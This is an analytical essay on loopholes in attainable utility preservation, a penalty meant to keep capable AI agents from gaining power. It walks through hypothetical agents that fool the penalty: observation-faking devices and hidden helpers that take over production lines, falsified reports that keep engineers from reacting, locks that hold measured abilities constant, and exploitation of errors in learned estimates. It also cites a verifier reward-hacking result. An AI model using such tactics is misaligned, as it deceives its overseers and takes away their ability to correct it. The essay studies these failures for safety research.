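# Loopholes in Attainable Utility Preservation for Highly Capable Agents

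## The penalty and what counts as a loophole

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting how much a reinforcement learning agent changes the world while it carries out a task. Alex Turner proposed it in 2018, while he was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and worked on it for the next several years. In reinforcement learning, designers specify a numerical reward and the agent learns which actions bring more of it. Designers can easily get the reward wrong. If they reward a factory robot only for reaching the far side of a room, it may take the shortest path even when that path runs through equipment. AUP keeps the flawed reward but subtracts a penalty whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue goals other than the one it was given.

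In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Turner described two uses for the penalty. The practical one is to have a robot do its job without breaking things. The other, far more ambitious, is to stop an agent from taking power when it is so capable that a badly written goal could make people lose control of the future. Minor damage like broken vases hardly matters in that case. By the time of the interview, Turner had lost much of the earlier enthusiasm for the ambitious use.

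### The formula

At each step, an agent is in a state of the world, s, and picks an action, a. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The main reward, R, is for the task the agent was given. A discount factor γ, below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

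The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the discounted total reward an agent can expect for some goal if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible for that goal. This is the agent's attainable utility after the action, and it measures what the agent could achieve, whether or not it ever pursues the goal. A robot that could sort boxes quickly has a high Q-value for sorting even if it never touches a box.

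Two more ingredients complete the set. The designers supply some auxiliary rewards, R₁ to R_N, which are side goals that serve only as gauges of ability. And the agent always has a no-op available, written ∅, the action of doing nothing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, then define the following, where Qᵢ is the Q-value for the i-th auxiliary reward:

Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, ∅)|

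Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Q_N(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The agent maximises R_AUP in place of R. Dividing the penalty by the scale, which works when all auxiliary rewards are positive, keeps the units from mattering because doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both the penalty and the scale. The designers choose the penalty weight λ, which Turner and colleagues loosely interpret as how strongly the designers suspect that R is wrong.

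Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary rewards, one for painting and one for sorting, and that after a no-op its Q-value for each is 5. The scale is therefore 10. The robot can assemble one widget, which uses up a little paint and earns a main reward of 0.5. Or it can take over the neighbouring production line, which earns 1 and leaves it much better equipped for everything. Counting this single step only:

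| Action | Main reward | Q, painting | Q, sorting | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale | R_AUP at λ = 1 | R_AUP at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assemble a widget | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Take over the line | 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 |

The robot assembles its widget at λ = 1 but takes over the line at λ = 0.5, and its behavior switches at about λ = 0.77.

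The takeover's entire penalty comes from increases in what the robot can achieve. Turner and colleagues justify penalising increases with the example of shutdown. A switched-off robot can achieve nothing, so its attainable utility falls to zero for every goal. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, then hiding from the designers raises the robot's Q-values compared with the no-op. A penalty on decreases alone would not penalise the robot for hiding. In their experiments, a variant that penalised only decreases did disable its off-switch.

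The penalty also depends on which "doing nothing" serves as the baseline. The initial inaction baseline compares the agent's present situation with what it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline, which the formula above uses, compares acting now with doing nothing now, at each step. Turner and colleagues prefer the stepwise version because of cases like a robot that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Under the initial baseline, the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays whole, because it would have broken without the robot, so the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the rescue only once. The drawback is that whatever the robot has already done becomes part of the baseline for its next action.

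### From ability to safety

The formula has no term for people or harm. It is connected to safety through power, which Turner takes to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money, computing hardware and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals should find the same things worth having, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the doctoral thesis that collects this work, Turner (2022) proves a version of this idea for simplified formal environments, showing that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions that no other rule beats) that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown.

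The step from there to catastrophe is a conjecture, which Turner states in a forum post, *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because ..." A goal counts as aligned here only if every policy that is optimal for it, for an agent that cares enough about the distant future, does what people want. Turner derives the conjecture from two claims. The first is that people can still get a good deal of what they want from the future as long as they keep control of it. The second is that, realistically, an agent has reason to take that control away only to gain power for its own goal.

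Turner names exceptions to the claim that unaligned goals usually make catastrophic plans optimal because such plans gain power. A goal whose only optimal policy is to do nothing is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" goal that values human suffering for its own sake would bring catastrophe without any need to seek power, and an AI could also mismanage a power grid and accidentally set off a nuclear war. The claim covers only the real world and other complex environments with several agents, so an unbeatable tic-tac-toe player is not a counterexample.

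If the conjecture holds, designers can skip the hardest part of the job, describing what people value, and only have to keep the agent from becoming much more powerful. AUP tries to do that by penalizing changes in ability. When the auxiliary goals are a random sample, the penalty estimates the average size of the change in attainable utility across all the goals in the pool. That average is at least as large as the size of the average change, which is the change in power. Turner notes in *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a post from February 2020, that the expected penalty is therefore at least as large as the change in the agent's power compared with inaction, which supports this approach.

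That bound limits only this agent's power to achieve the goals in the pool at the time of the comparison. An agent can arrange to gain power in some other respect, later, or through someone else without violating it.

The penalty measures changes in the agent's abilities rather than in people's, which leaves another gap. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Turner why it measures what the robot can do, when a broken vase seems bad because people can no longer use it. Turner said this was partly for convenience, since the robot's possible actions are known and a person's are very hard to write down. He also argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing once corrected, then there is a limit to how much people can lose. But he granted that the two kinds of ability can differ, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.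 The argument also depends on people remaining able to correct the robot, and a clever plan might remove that ability.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the premise about power. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) separates three claims that are often made together: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorems establish it. He grants that money would help with many personal goals, but points out that it does not follow that someone would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because most people also care about other things.

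This seems a fair objection to the conjecture as a forecast. It does less damage to AUP, which needs only the weaker claim that if an agent's best plan is catastrophic, the plan involves gaining power. If Thorstad is right, the penalty would have fewer dangerous agents to restrain, but it would restrain them just as well. A more serious problem for AUP would be a common kind of catastrophe that involves no gain in power, like the power grid accident.

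### What counts as a loophole

A loophole is a plan that receives a low penalty even though it causes the power gain or harm that the penalty was meant to prevent. "Low" means low compared with the penalty on ordinary useful work, since the agent chooses between plans.

The factory example shows how a loophole differs from a badly chosen λ. In the table, the formula does penalize the takeover, by 0.7, but at λ = 0.5 the robot still scores higher by taking over. The designers can fix that by raising λ to 1, and the robot then keeps making widgets.

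Now suppose the robot finds a roundabout way to take over the line that keeps its Q-values for painting and sorting close to 5 throughout, so that the scaled penalty is 0.05, the same as for assembling a widget. The takeover is then worth 1 − 0.05λ and the widget 0.5 − 0.05λ, so the takeover is worth more than the widget at every λ. Raising λ can even make matters worse. When λ is between 10 and 20, the widget is worth less than doing nothing but the takeover is still worth more, so the robot will only do what the designers wanted to prevent. Above 20 it does nothing at all. A rough test for a loophole is therefore to raise λ and see whether the useful plans stop being worthwhile before the harmful one does.

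Loopholes are also distinct from cases where the agent does not optimise the formula. Even if the formula is flawless, the trained system might follow some other aim that happened to earn good scores in training, a concern known as the inner alignment problem. Turner told AXRP that limiting an agent's impact does not address this problem. Similarly, an agent whose learned Q-values are wrong maximises a distorted version of the formula.

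Not every bad result is a failure of the penalty. If a robot paints cars the wrong colour because its main reward specified that colour, the harm is small, and AUP leaves it to the designers to correct. They can do so as long as the robot has not gained the power to stop them.

### An agent that finds the best plan

Arguments about loopholes assume that the agent can find the best plan for the formula exactly as written. This is too pessimistic for a weak agent, which can't use a plan it can't find. The assumption suits the ambitious use of AUP, where the worry is that the agent plans better than the people who wrote the penalty, so they cannot list its plans in advance. Turner's February 2020 post makes roughly the same distinction. It was optimistic about AUP "basically solving" side effects, but only for AI below human level.

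The 2019 and 2020 experiments did not test highly capable agents. In 2019 Turner and colleagues reported that AUP got the best available outcome in all five of their small gridworlds (simulated rooms divided into squares), while an ordinary learning agent caused the side effect in three. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single auxiliary reward, AUP cut side effects to between 28% and roughly 75% of an ordinary agent's, depending on the task. A gridworld agent whose only actions are four moves and a no-op has little chance to build a helper or hide its strength, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that AUP has no loopholes. Turner writes in his thesis that it does not present an approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

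Turner has since warned against treating reward as what a trained system pursues. Turner argued in 2022 that reward in training mostly strengthens whatever computations led up to it. A system rewarded for putting trash away may learn the goal of putting trash away without aiming at the reward itself. Turner later softened one part of this view, because language models have already learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins and so might learn to seek it, but still does not expect that to happen spontaneously. If the warning is right, a system trained on R_AUP may never look for gaps in it, but it may not respect the penalty either.

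The assumption that the agent maximises the formula fits better where a program applies the formula directly to choose each action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does this with a descendant of AUP. One model proposes several actions and scores them by its own preferences. A group of weaker overseers, which stand in for the Q-values, score the same actions. The program then picks the action with the highest value of the proposing model's score minus λ times the summed differences between the overseers' scores for that action and for a cautious default. This maximises the formula only over the few proposed actions, and a plan that avoids a penalty from every overseer would go through no matter how the proposing model was trained.

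## Gaining power while the measured goals stay constant

An agent whose Q-values are exactly right can still gain power with little penalty if its ability to achieve the goals its designers measure no longer reflects what it can do in general. Turner's first full account of AUP, the 2018 forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, contains a theorem that is true but gives much less protection against this than it appears to.

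### The theorem and its limits

The 2018 version of AUP measures every goal that a computer program could express, not only painting and sorting. Each goal is a utility function, a rule that gives a score between 0 and 1 to any sequence of the agent's actions and observations. The penalty adds up the changes in attainable utility across all these goals, and a goal's weight halves with each extra bit in its program. A goal whose program is ten bits longer therefore counts about a thousandth as much.

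Turner proved that if an action a changes the agent's Q-value for its main goal, compared with the no-op ∅, then a also changes its Q-value for at least one other goal. He called this theorem "no free attainable utility". Roughly, the proof is that the agent controls its own actions whether or not it takes a, so a can only raise the Q-value for the main goal by making some high-scoring observation more likely. That also raises the Q-value for any other goal that gives the same observation a high score, and at least one such goal must exist.

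A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Turner published the post, found this proof unclear, because an action that makes a favourable observation more likely may also make an unfavourable one more likely. The commenter offered a shorter proof, which uses the goal that scores 1 for every history in which the agent does a at this point and 0 for every history in which it does nothing. This goal's Q-value is 1 after a and 0 after the no-op, which completes the proof.

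The shorter proof also shows how weak the theorem is. Every action except the no-op changes attainable utility by a full point for the goal of having taken that action, whether the action is assembling a widget or taking over the neighbouring production line. The theorem guarantees that attainable utility changes for some goal, but it doesn't establish how large the total change is or whether a dangerous action causes more change than a harmless one.

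The theorem also requires the full set of goals, and Turner conceded that no real application could include every computable goal. If the designers measure only painting and sorting, the agent may change its ability to achieve a goal they left out. Another commenter asked whether there is any reason to think a strong optimiser could not find a plan that scores very well on its main goal, leaves every measured goal exactly where inaction would have left it, and is not what people want. The theorem rules out a perfect version of such a plan when the set includes all computable goals, but not when it includes only a few.

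Even a goal inside the set may have almost no effect on the penalty. A commenter on the same post imagined a world with three goals, A, B and R, where R is the agent's real goal and takes a long program to write down. Suppose A and B each have a weight of 1/4 and R has a weight of 2⁻³⁰, about a billionth. The agent can fully achieve A and has no influence over B, so its Q-values for them are 1 and 0. It then builds a powerful helper that pursues R but would switch to A on request. The Q-values for A and B don't change. The Q-value for R may have risen from 0.01 to 1, but that adds only about a billionth to the penalty.

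Turner's main hope rested on instrumental convergence rather than the theorem. He argued that a gain in power should change the agent's ability to achieve a random handful of goals, or even the single goal of staying switched on. He also argued that an objectively large impact should be large for a reason that is simple to describe, and that many goals should therefore share that reason. The constructions below challenge both claims.

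### A device that controls what the agent observes

In AI safety, wireheading means tampering with the measurement of success instead of succeeding. Turner's 2018 post lists a variant called observational wireheading, in which the agent tampers with the measurement of its own abilities. Daniel Demski suggested the idea to Turner that summer, and Stuart Armstrong formalized it in September.

In the factory example, the robot's painting goal scores what its camera reports, and the best attainable score after a no-op is 5. The robot builds a device that sits between the camera and the factory and watches what the robot does. If the robot starts to act as a painter would, the device displays the pictures the robot would have seen had it never built the device, so the best attainable painting score is still 5. The device treats sorting the same way. While the robot pursues neither goal, the device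 takes over the neighbouring line. Both Q-values stay level throughout, so the penalty stays near zero.

Armstrong's version is tighter because his device does not need to detect anything. The agent's possible first actions include the no-op, an action with no effect (such as pressing a dead button), and launching a powerful helper. The helper pursues the agent's main goal in the world while controlling everything the agent observes. Whatever the agent does afterwards, its observations have exactly the same probabilities in all three cases.

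A small invented set of goals is enough to see what follows for the penalty:

| Goal scores 1 if... | Weight | Q after no-op | Q after dead button | Q after launching the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the camera shows a blue box | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| the first action was the dead button | 1/16 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the first action was launching the helper | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Pressing the dead button and launching the helper each have a penalty of 1/16. Armstrong shows that the two penalties are also approximately equal over the whole set of computable goals. Swapping the names of the two actions throughout any goal gives another goal, whose program is about as long and whose weight is therefore about the same. Because the observations are identical, launching the helper has the same effect on the first goal as pressing the dead button has on the second. Summing over all such pairs therefore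 gives about the same penalty for both actions.

Turner's theorem holds here but doesn't help. The helper incurs a penalty, but only as much as an action that changes nothing. A penalty strict enough to forbid the helper would also forbid the dead button and presumably every other action, so this is a loophole in the full sense.

The argument works only if the measured goals score the agent's actions and observations while the main goal refers to the world. Armstrong admits that this is a slight cheat. If the main goal is the agent's best estimate of how many paperclips exist, launching the helper raises it enormously, although nothing the agent ever sees will change. If the main goal scored only observations, the helper would be useless to the agent. The helper must also be able to control every observation, which would be hard for any machine. Turner expected the materials and energy that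 such schemes use up to limit them in practice, which seems right for a weak agent but is much less reassuring for a strong one.

In a more everyday example from the same discussion, one of the measured goals is to win an online game of Go against a friend. The agent's first action irreversibly replaces the friend with a simple Go program that plays under the friend's name. The agent can no longer beat its friend, but if the goal scores only a sequence of screens, its measured ability to achieve the goal doesn't fall, because the screens can still show a win. Turner replied that the goal never included a check on who the opponent was, and that the agent's ability to achieve a goal with such a check would change as it should. The commenter answered that checking the displayed name doesn't help, since the first action made the name unreliable. The same trick works against any check that relies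 on the agent's observations.

### Measuring the world instead

Armstrong proposes replacing goals about observations with goals about the world. The swap of names then stops working, because the value of a goal like "the neighbouring line still belongs to its owners" changes when the helper takes over but not when the agent presses a dead button. He notes that this comes close to twenty billion questions, his earlier proposal for low-impact AI, which penalises the agent for disturbing any of a very large number of chosen facts about the world.

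The drawback is that somebody has to choose the facts thoroughly. Armstrong had already raised this in a comment on Turner's post. One action in his example switches off the agent's observations for an hour. The other launches a helper that uses the hour to kill everyone and replace them with robots that behave as the people would have. An hour later, the agent's observations are the same either way. Its ability to achieve a goal about living people would change, but this would be measured only if that goal is on the list.

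A list of things worth measuring brings some notion of human preferences back into AUP. Turner's 2018 post counted the absence of any such notion among the method's most startling successes. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who studies side effects, told AXRP in 2021 that an impact measure probably couldn't be both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to another researcher, Rohin Shah.

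Writing a long list of things to measure could still be far easier than writing down everything people care about, and a rough list may be enough for ordinary robots. A rough list is riskier with a strong optimiser, because the penalty doesn't stop it from changing anything the list leaves out.

### The machine that caps survival

Turner's later post *Scaling to Superhuman* (2020) describes a scheme that even a perfect set of goals about the world would not block. The agent actually limits its own ability to achieve the measured goal, without any false observations.

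The post begins with a single auxiliary reward, survival, which is 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Turner thought it a good proxy for power, since gathering resources, avoiding the off-switch and taking over the world all make an agent better able to survive. But suppose the agent builds a machine that analyses the agent's behaviour and, if it detects an attempt to maximise survival, restricts the agent to its original survival value. The agent can then become much better at its main goal, and much more powerful, while its measured ability to survive stays the same.

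This has a problem as Turner states it. A Q-value is the value of the best plan of any kind, and the best way to survive next to such a machine may be to imitate an agent that is pursuing its main goal, since the machine leaves that agent alone. If the agent's real plan keeps it switched on for longer than before, the imitation does too, and the Q-value for survival rises after all.

The scheme still works in a modified form. Say the discount factor is 0.9, so staying on forever is worth 10. The designers will probably retire the factory robot before long, so its survival value after a no-op is 6. The main reward is for widgets coming off the lines, whether or not the robot is still running.

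| Plan | Q, survival | Q, main reward | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Take over the lines | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Take over, with a machine that stops only open attempts to survive | 9, by imitation | 9 | 0.5 |
| Take over, with a machine that retires the robot on its original schedule and keeps the lines running | 6 | 9 | 0 |

In the last row, no plan lets the robot survive longer than it would have anyway, so the penalty is zero. The owners still lose their lines. This version works only if the main reward keeps coming without the robot. That is a real restriction, but many badly written goals would meet it.

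Survival is also an awkward example, because almost any long-running plan serves it by accident. Painting and sorting are easier to hold constant. An agent that makes widgets all day paints nothing, so imitating it does nothing for the painting goal. Turner's original machine would therefore be enough. It leaves the agent alone while the agent makes widgets, and otherwise limits it to the painting and sorting it could have managed before. In this case, the machine works only if the agent's real plan does not serve the measured goals.

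Turner's diagnosis applies beyond the machine. If designers select hard for plans that do well on the main goal without gaining power as the formula measures it, they shouldn't be surprised to get plans that exploit any gap between measured and actual power.

### Intent verification

Turner already knew about observational wireheading when he published the 2018 post, which proposes a patch called intent verification. It assumes that an agent honestly working towards its main goal should only take steps that make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Steps that exist only to keep the penalty down do not do that, so a rule can detect and forbid them.

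The rule forbids them with a penalty of 1.01, which comes from how the 2018 version scales penalties. That version divides each penalty by N times the penalty for a tiny reference action, making one paperclip, where N is a budget the designers choose, rather than by the Q-values after a no-op. The main goal never scores above 1, while doing nothing scores at least 0 and has no penalty. An action with a scaled penalty above 1 is therefore always worth less than doing nothing, so the agent never takes it.

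Before each action, the test compares the best score on the main goal that the agent could still reach after taking the action with the best it could still reach after a no-op. Both scores cover a long fixed period that Turner calls an epoch, for example a hundred years, and neither includes the impact penalty. The action gets a penalty of 1.01 unless its score is strictly higher.

The test seems to block the device on the robot's camera. Building a screen to show the robot false pictures makes no widgets, so it leaves the robot no closer to a high widget count than waiting would. The test therefore rules out that step, and without the screen the takeover incurs its full penalty. When Armstrong raised his version, Turner replied that setting up the device would involve many such steps.

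The second target is what Turner calls ex ante offsetting, in which an early action sets off events that shrink a later penalty. Suppose the robot can rebuild its line overnight, which is worth 0.5 on its main goal. In the morning the engineers would react by reorganising the plant. This would greatly change the robot's abilities and bring a scaled penalty of 0.6, so the plan is worth −0.1. But the robot could first alter the morning report so that the engineers notice nothing. Altering the report brings a penalty of 0.05 and cuts the later one to 0.1, which makes the plan worth 0.35.

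Turner had already proved that the agent cannot reduce its total penalty afterwards, because the penalty is a sum of absolute values and adding another term never makes such a sum smaller. The proof covers what Turner calls ex post offsetting, as when the robot puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. It does not cover an early step that makes later terms smaller before they arise. The intent test is meant to fill that gap by forbidding the robot to alter the report if doing so yields no extra widgets.

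All this assumes that each action is small. An action as large as "go to the store and buy food" can combine useful work with evasion. Launching Armstrong's helper, for example, is a single action that raises the main goal enormously, and it passes the test. Turner suggested a stricter rule for such cases, under which the agent may only do nothing or take the action that an unrestricted maximiser of its main goal would take. An unrestricted maximiser would take over without the disguise, so the rule bans the helper, and the ordinary penalty deals with the open takeover. However, Turner had a low opinion of using such coarse actions.

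### The dispute over the test

Armstrong objected that ordinary care also fails the test. A robot fetching coffee should avoid crushing a baby on the way, but avoiding the baby sets back the goal of fetching coffee. He argued that, at a fine enough level of detail, every plan except the best one contains steps that set back the main goal, so the test cannot distinguish a careful agent from an evasive one.

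Suppose the robot is on a grid with the coffee five squares straight ahead and the baby on the path, and coffee is worth more the sooner it arrives. If the robot steps forward, the coffee arrives at step 5. If it waits one turn and then goes straight ahead, the coffee arrives at step 6. If it steps left to go around the baby, it still has six squares to go, so the coffee arrives at step 7. The test bans the sidestep because it is worse than waiting, so the only movement that passes leads towards the baby. This happens because the test leaves out the impact penalty when it works out the best continuation, which then goes straight over the baby.

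Turner first answered that a robot that crushes a baby is likely to be shut off, so avoiding the baby may well be better for coffee too. Armstrong replied that avoiding the baby is then the best action for coffee, so the objection about careful but inferior actions still stands. Turner also answered that many inferior actions still beat doing nothing, such as making one paperclip when the agent could make a thousand. Armstrong then described a paperclip machine that asks how many paperclips to make and, when told one, asks whether the agent is sure it wants no more. Saying yes gives up the chance of more paperclips, which leaves the agent worse off than if it had not answered. Agreeing to let the machine hide the agent's impact would fail the test for much the same reason.

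Turner seems right that a plan can fall short of the best one without containing a forbidden step, because the test compares each action with waiting, not with the best action. But the sidestep and paperclip machine examples show that the test forbids much of what people would want a careful agent to do, including taking detours and stopping when the job is done. Turner acknowledged that the extent of this problem was an open question, and invited suggestions for relaxing the rule. He also thought a test that was too strict was better than one that was too lax. If so, Armstrong's remaining objection is about usefulness, since a robot that may not sidestep is safe but will often have to stand still.

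The test can also make the agent delay its plan. Suppose an epoch lasts 100 steps, the plan takes 10, everything is predictable, and the main goal gives the same reward whenever the agent finishes. At step 1, the agent can reach the same best score whether it starts or waits, so starting is no improvement and the test forbids it. The same is true at every step until step 91, when the agent starts because one more delay would make the plan impossible.

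Turner agreed that this follows in such an environment but did not expect the situation to be common, and his reply is sound. In the later version of AUP, the discount factor makes a plan worth less if the agent delays it. With γ = 0.9, a plan worth 1 now is worth 0.9 if the agent starts one step later, so starting now passes. A small chance of breaking down while waiting has the same effect. One worry remains, because Turner himself listed as a flaw that the 2018 penalty captures less of an action's long-term impact as the epoch runs out, which makes the end of the epoch a bad time for an agent to begin its work.

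The more serious problem is that a single step can serve both the trick and the main goal. Turner defends the test on the grounds that each known trick seems to involve at least one step that doesn't help the main goal. Whether altering the morning report is such a step depends on what the engineers would have done. If they would only have moved the robot's paint supplies around, hiding the rebuilt line makes no extra widgets, and the test bans it. If they would have shut the line down, hiding it saves a great many widgets, and the test allows it. The robot therefore has a legitimate-looking reason to prevent the reactions people would most want to preserve, the ones that stop it.

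By 2018 the debate was partly about the burden of proof. Turner argued that nobody had found a way around intent verification. The commenter who had pressed hardest on AUP's assumptions replied, about the method generally, that failing to think of a bad scenario was not persuasive, and asked for an argument covering "all possible cases". The commenter's standard seems right for an agent that plans better than its designers. Turner's own post warned that more strange tactics probably existed.

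Suppose the robot wants the neighbouring line. Before taking control, it fits a lock that even the robot cannot undo, so that the line can make only widgets. The lock stops managers from switching the line to other products, so the robot does better by fitting it than by waiting, and an unrestricted widget-maximiser would probably want it too. The lock passes both forms of the test. Once the robot has control, the locked line can neither paint nor sort, so the robot's Q-values for both stay at 5. The penalty is zero, and the robot has neither used false pictures nor taken any step solely to lower it. Only the number of widgets the robot can make has changed, and the repair Turner proposed in 2020 measures that ability directly.

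## Errors in learned estimates of attainable utility

The loopholes described so far would work even if the designers knew every Q-value exactly, which they never do outside toy worlds. The 2019 gridworlds had a few dozen states each, so a table could hold a learned value for every action in every state. A SafeLife level has billions of states, so designers train a neural network to estimate the Q-values and compute the penalty from its estimates.

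The network's estimates of attainable utility will be too high for some actions and too low for others. If the agent picked actions at random, these errors would roughly cancel out. But it picks the action with the highest R_AUP, so among actions that bring a lot of power, it tends to favor those whose power gain the network underestimates. The more actions the agent compares, the larger the underestimates it finds.

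### How search finds the errors

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one auxiliary reward and every risky action actually raises the agent's attainable utility for it by 5. The network's estimate of each change has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, independent across actions. Ignoring the scaling factor, the penalty is the size of the estimated change, so the agent does best with the risky action whose estimate is closest to zero.

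| Risky actions compared | Lowest estimated change, on average | Smallest penalty, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 0.06 |

With 1,000 candidates, some risky action shows almost no penalty, although it changes the agent's abilities as much as all the others do.

Suppose each risky action earns a main reward of 1, while assembling a widget earns 0.5 and has a correctly estimated penalty of 0.5. With exact estimates, the agent prefers the widget at any λ between about 0.11 and 1. If it compares 10 risky actions, that range shrinks to between 0.33 and 1. With 100, the best risky action has about the same estimated penalty as the widget and twice the reward, so no λ makes the agent choose the widget. This happens because the agent takes the best score among many actions, and it doesn't require any knowledge that the network is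 wrong.

Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse. James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced it in 2006 with an example reproduced in *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each option's value has an unbiased normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option will, on average, overestimate its value by 0.85.

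The illustration is pessimistic in one respect, because all its risky actions are equally risky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models the same kind of selection for language models that rewrite their own instructions, and the outcome depends on how much of the variation among the estimates is real. If none of it is, as in the illustration, the action with the smallest penalty is as risky as any other. If the true changes also varied around 5 with a standard deviation of 2, half of the variation would be real, and an action with an estimate near zero would have a true change of 2.5 on average. Search would find somewhat safer actions, but their penalties would still be far too low.

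Searching over more actions worsens only the errors that differ from action to action. If the network overrates every action in a state by the same amount, the error cancels, because the penalty subtracts one estimate from another. If the network is wrong only about the no-op, every estimated change shifts by the same amount, however many actions the agent compares.

The effect of errors also depends on their distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Optimising a flawed measure stays useful if the true goal has heavier tails than the error, meaning that the goal takes extreme values more often than the error does. If the error has heavier tails, further optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful.

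The worrying case for AUP is a network that is nearly always right but occasionally misses a change in attainable utility entirely. Suppose it measures the change perfectly for 999 of every 1,000 risky actions and reports no change for the remaining one. Its average error is 0.005, which would look excellent in a test. Yet an agent that compares 1,000 risky actions has a 63% chance of finding at least one whose change the network misses, and with 5,000 the chance is 99%.

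### Where the errors come from

Too little data is the most common cause of these errors. The network has to learn what the agent could achieve for goals it isn't pursuing, in states it may rarely have visited. Sensible designers will not let the agent practise takeovers, so data will probably be scarcest for the actions the penalty is meant to prevent.

Estimates can also go out of date if designers freeze the network while the agent is still learning its task. The agent later reaches states that the network never trained on, and it may also have become more skilled. A Q-value should measure the best the agent could do, but a learned estimate reflects what the agent managed during training. Suppose the designers train the network before the robot can drive a forklift. Getting a forklift key then correctly adds nothing to the robot's estimated abilities. Once the robot has learned to drive,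 the key gives it access to the paint store and the neighbouring line, but the frozen network's estimates still don't change when the robot gets the key.

Finally, the agent can cause the errors itself. If the network keeps learning from the robot's own experience, the robot can paint badly whenever it works near the neighbouring line, so that the network wrongly learns that controlling the line doesn't help with painting. The true Q-value for painting then rises from 5 to 9 after a takeover, while the estimate stays at 5. The device on the robot's camera held the attainable score constant even for exact Q-values, whereas here the score rises and only the estimate is wrong. The trick works only if the agent takes into account how its behaviour now will affect its penalties later, which a weak learner is unlikely to do. Designers can prevent it by freezing the network and keeping it out of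 the agent's reach, but then the estimates go out of date.

### What the SafeLife study did

Turner and colleagues chose a fixed network for their 2020 SafeLife study. The agent first took 100,000 random steps, and they used the screens from those steps to train an image encoder, a network that compresses each screen into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. Another network learned the Q-values for this reward over the next million steps. From then to step 5 million, the Q-network stayed fixed while the agent trained on R_AUP, with λ rising gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

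The study contains some signs of poor estimates. Side effects mostly increased when the encoder compressed each screen into several numbers instead of one. Turner and colleagues found that the resulting auxiliary rewards were harder to learn and presumed that the Q-functions were poor. One reviewer objected that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of a richer auxiliary reward from the effect of a worse estimate. The Q-network also had less information than the agent, because it learned from down-sampled pictures of the screen while the agent used the game's internal state. Two situations that the agent could tell apart might therefore give the Q-network the same input, and more training would not fix that.

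A reviewer asked Turner and colleagues whether longer training might make an agent "overfit" the single auxiliary reward and cause more side effects. In response, they extended three runs from 5 million to 15 million steps. Side effects fell by 24% on an easy building task, 53% on a harder version with more fragile patterns, and 12% on a task of clearing away red cells, but rose by 17% on a building task in which random sources keep adding living cells.

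If the agent had been steadily learning to exploit errors in the fixed network, side effects should have grown on most of the tasks. They fell on three of the four, which is evidence against rapid, general exploitation in SafeLife. The rise on the fourth could be due to exploitation, chance or the difficulty of a random environment, and three runs are too few to tell which.

The longer runs provide much less evidence about power. The side-effect score counts disturbed green cells, and nobody compared the network's Q-values with the true ones. The agent chooses from a handful of moves at each step, so it has few candidates to search. It also played the same small set of levels it had trained on. In a separate experiment, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. AUP still caused fewer than an ordinary agent, even when every episode took place in a new level.

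If Turner is right that trained systems need not pursue reward, they are less likely to search deliberately for errors in the penalty. They can still learn to exploit these errors, because training strengthens behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because its estimated penalty is too low.

### Flawed scores and stronger learners

A learner trained against a fixed, flawed score can achieve a high score while usually failing the task. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) gave a small language model the task of replacing the digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each answer, checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's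 answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

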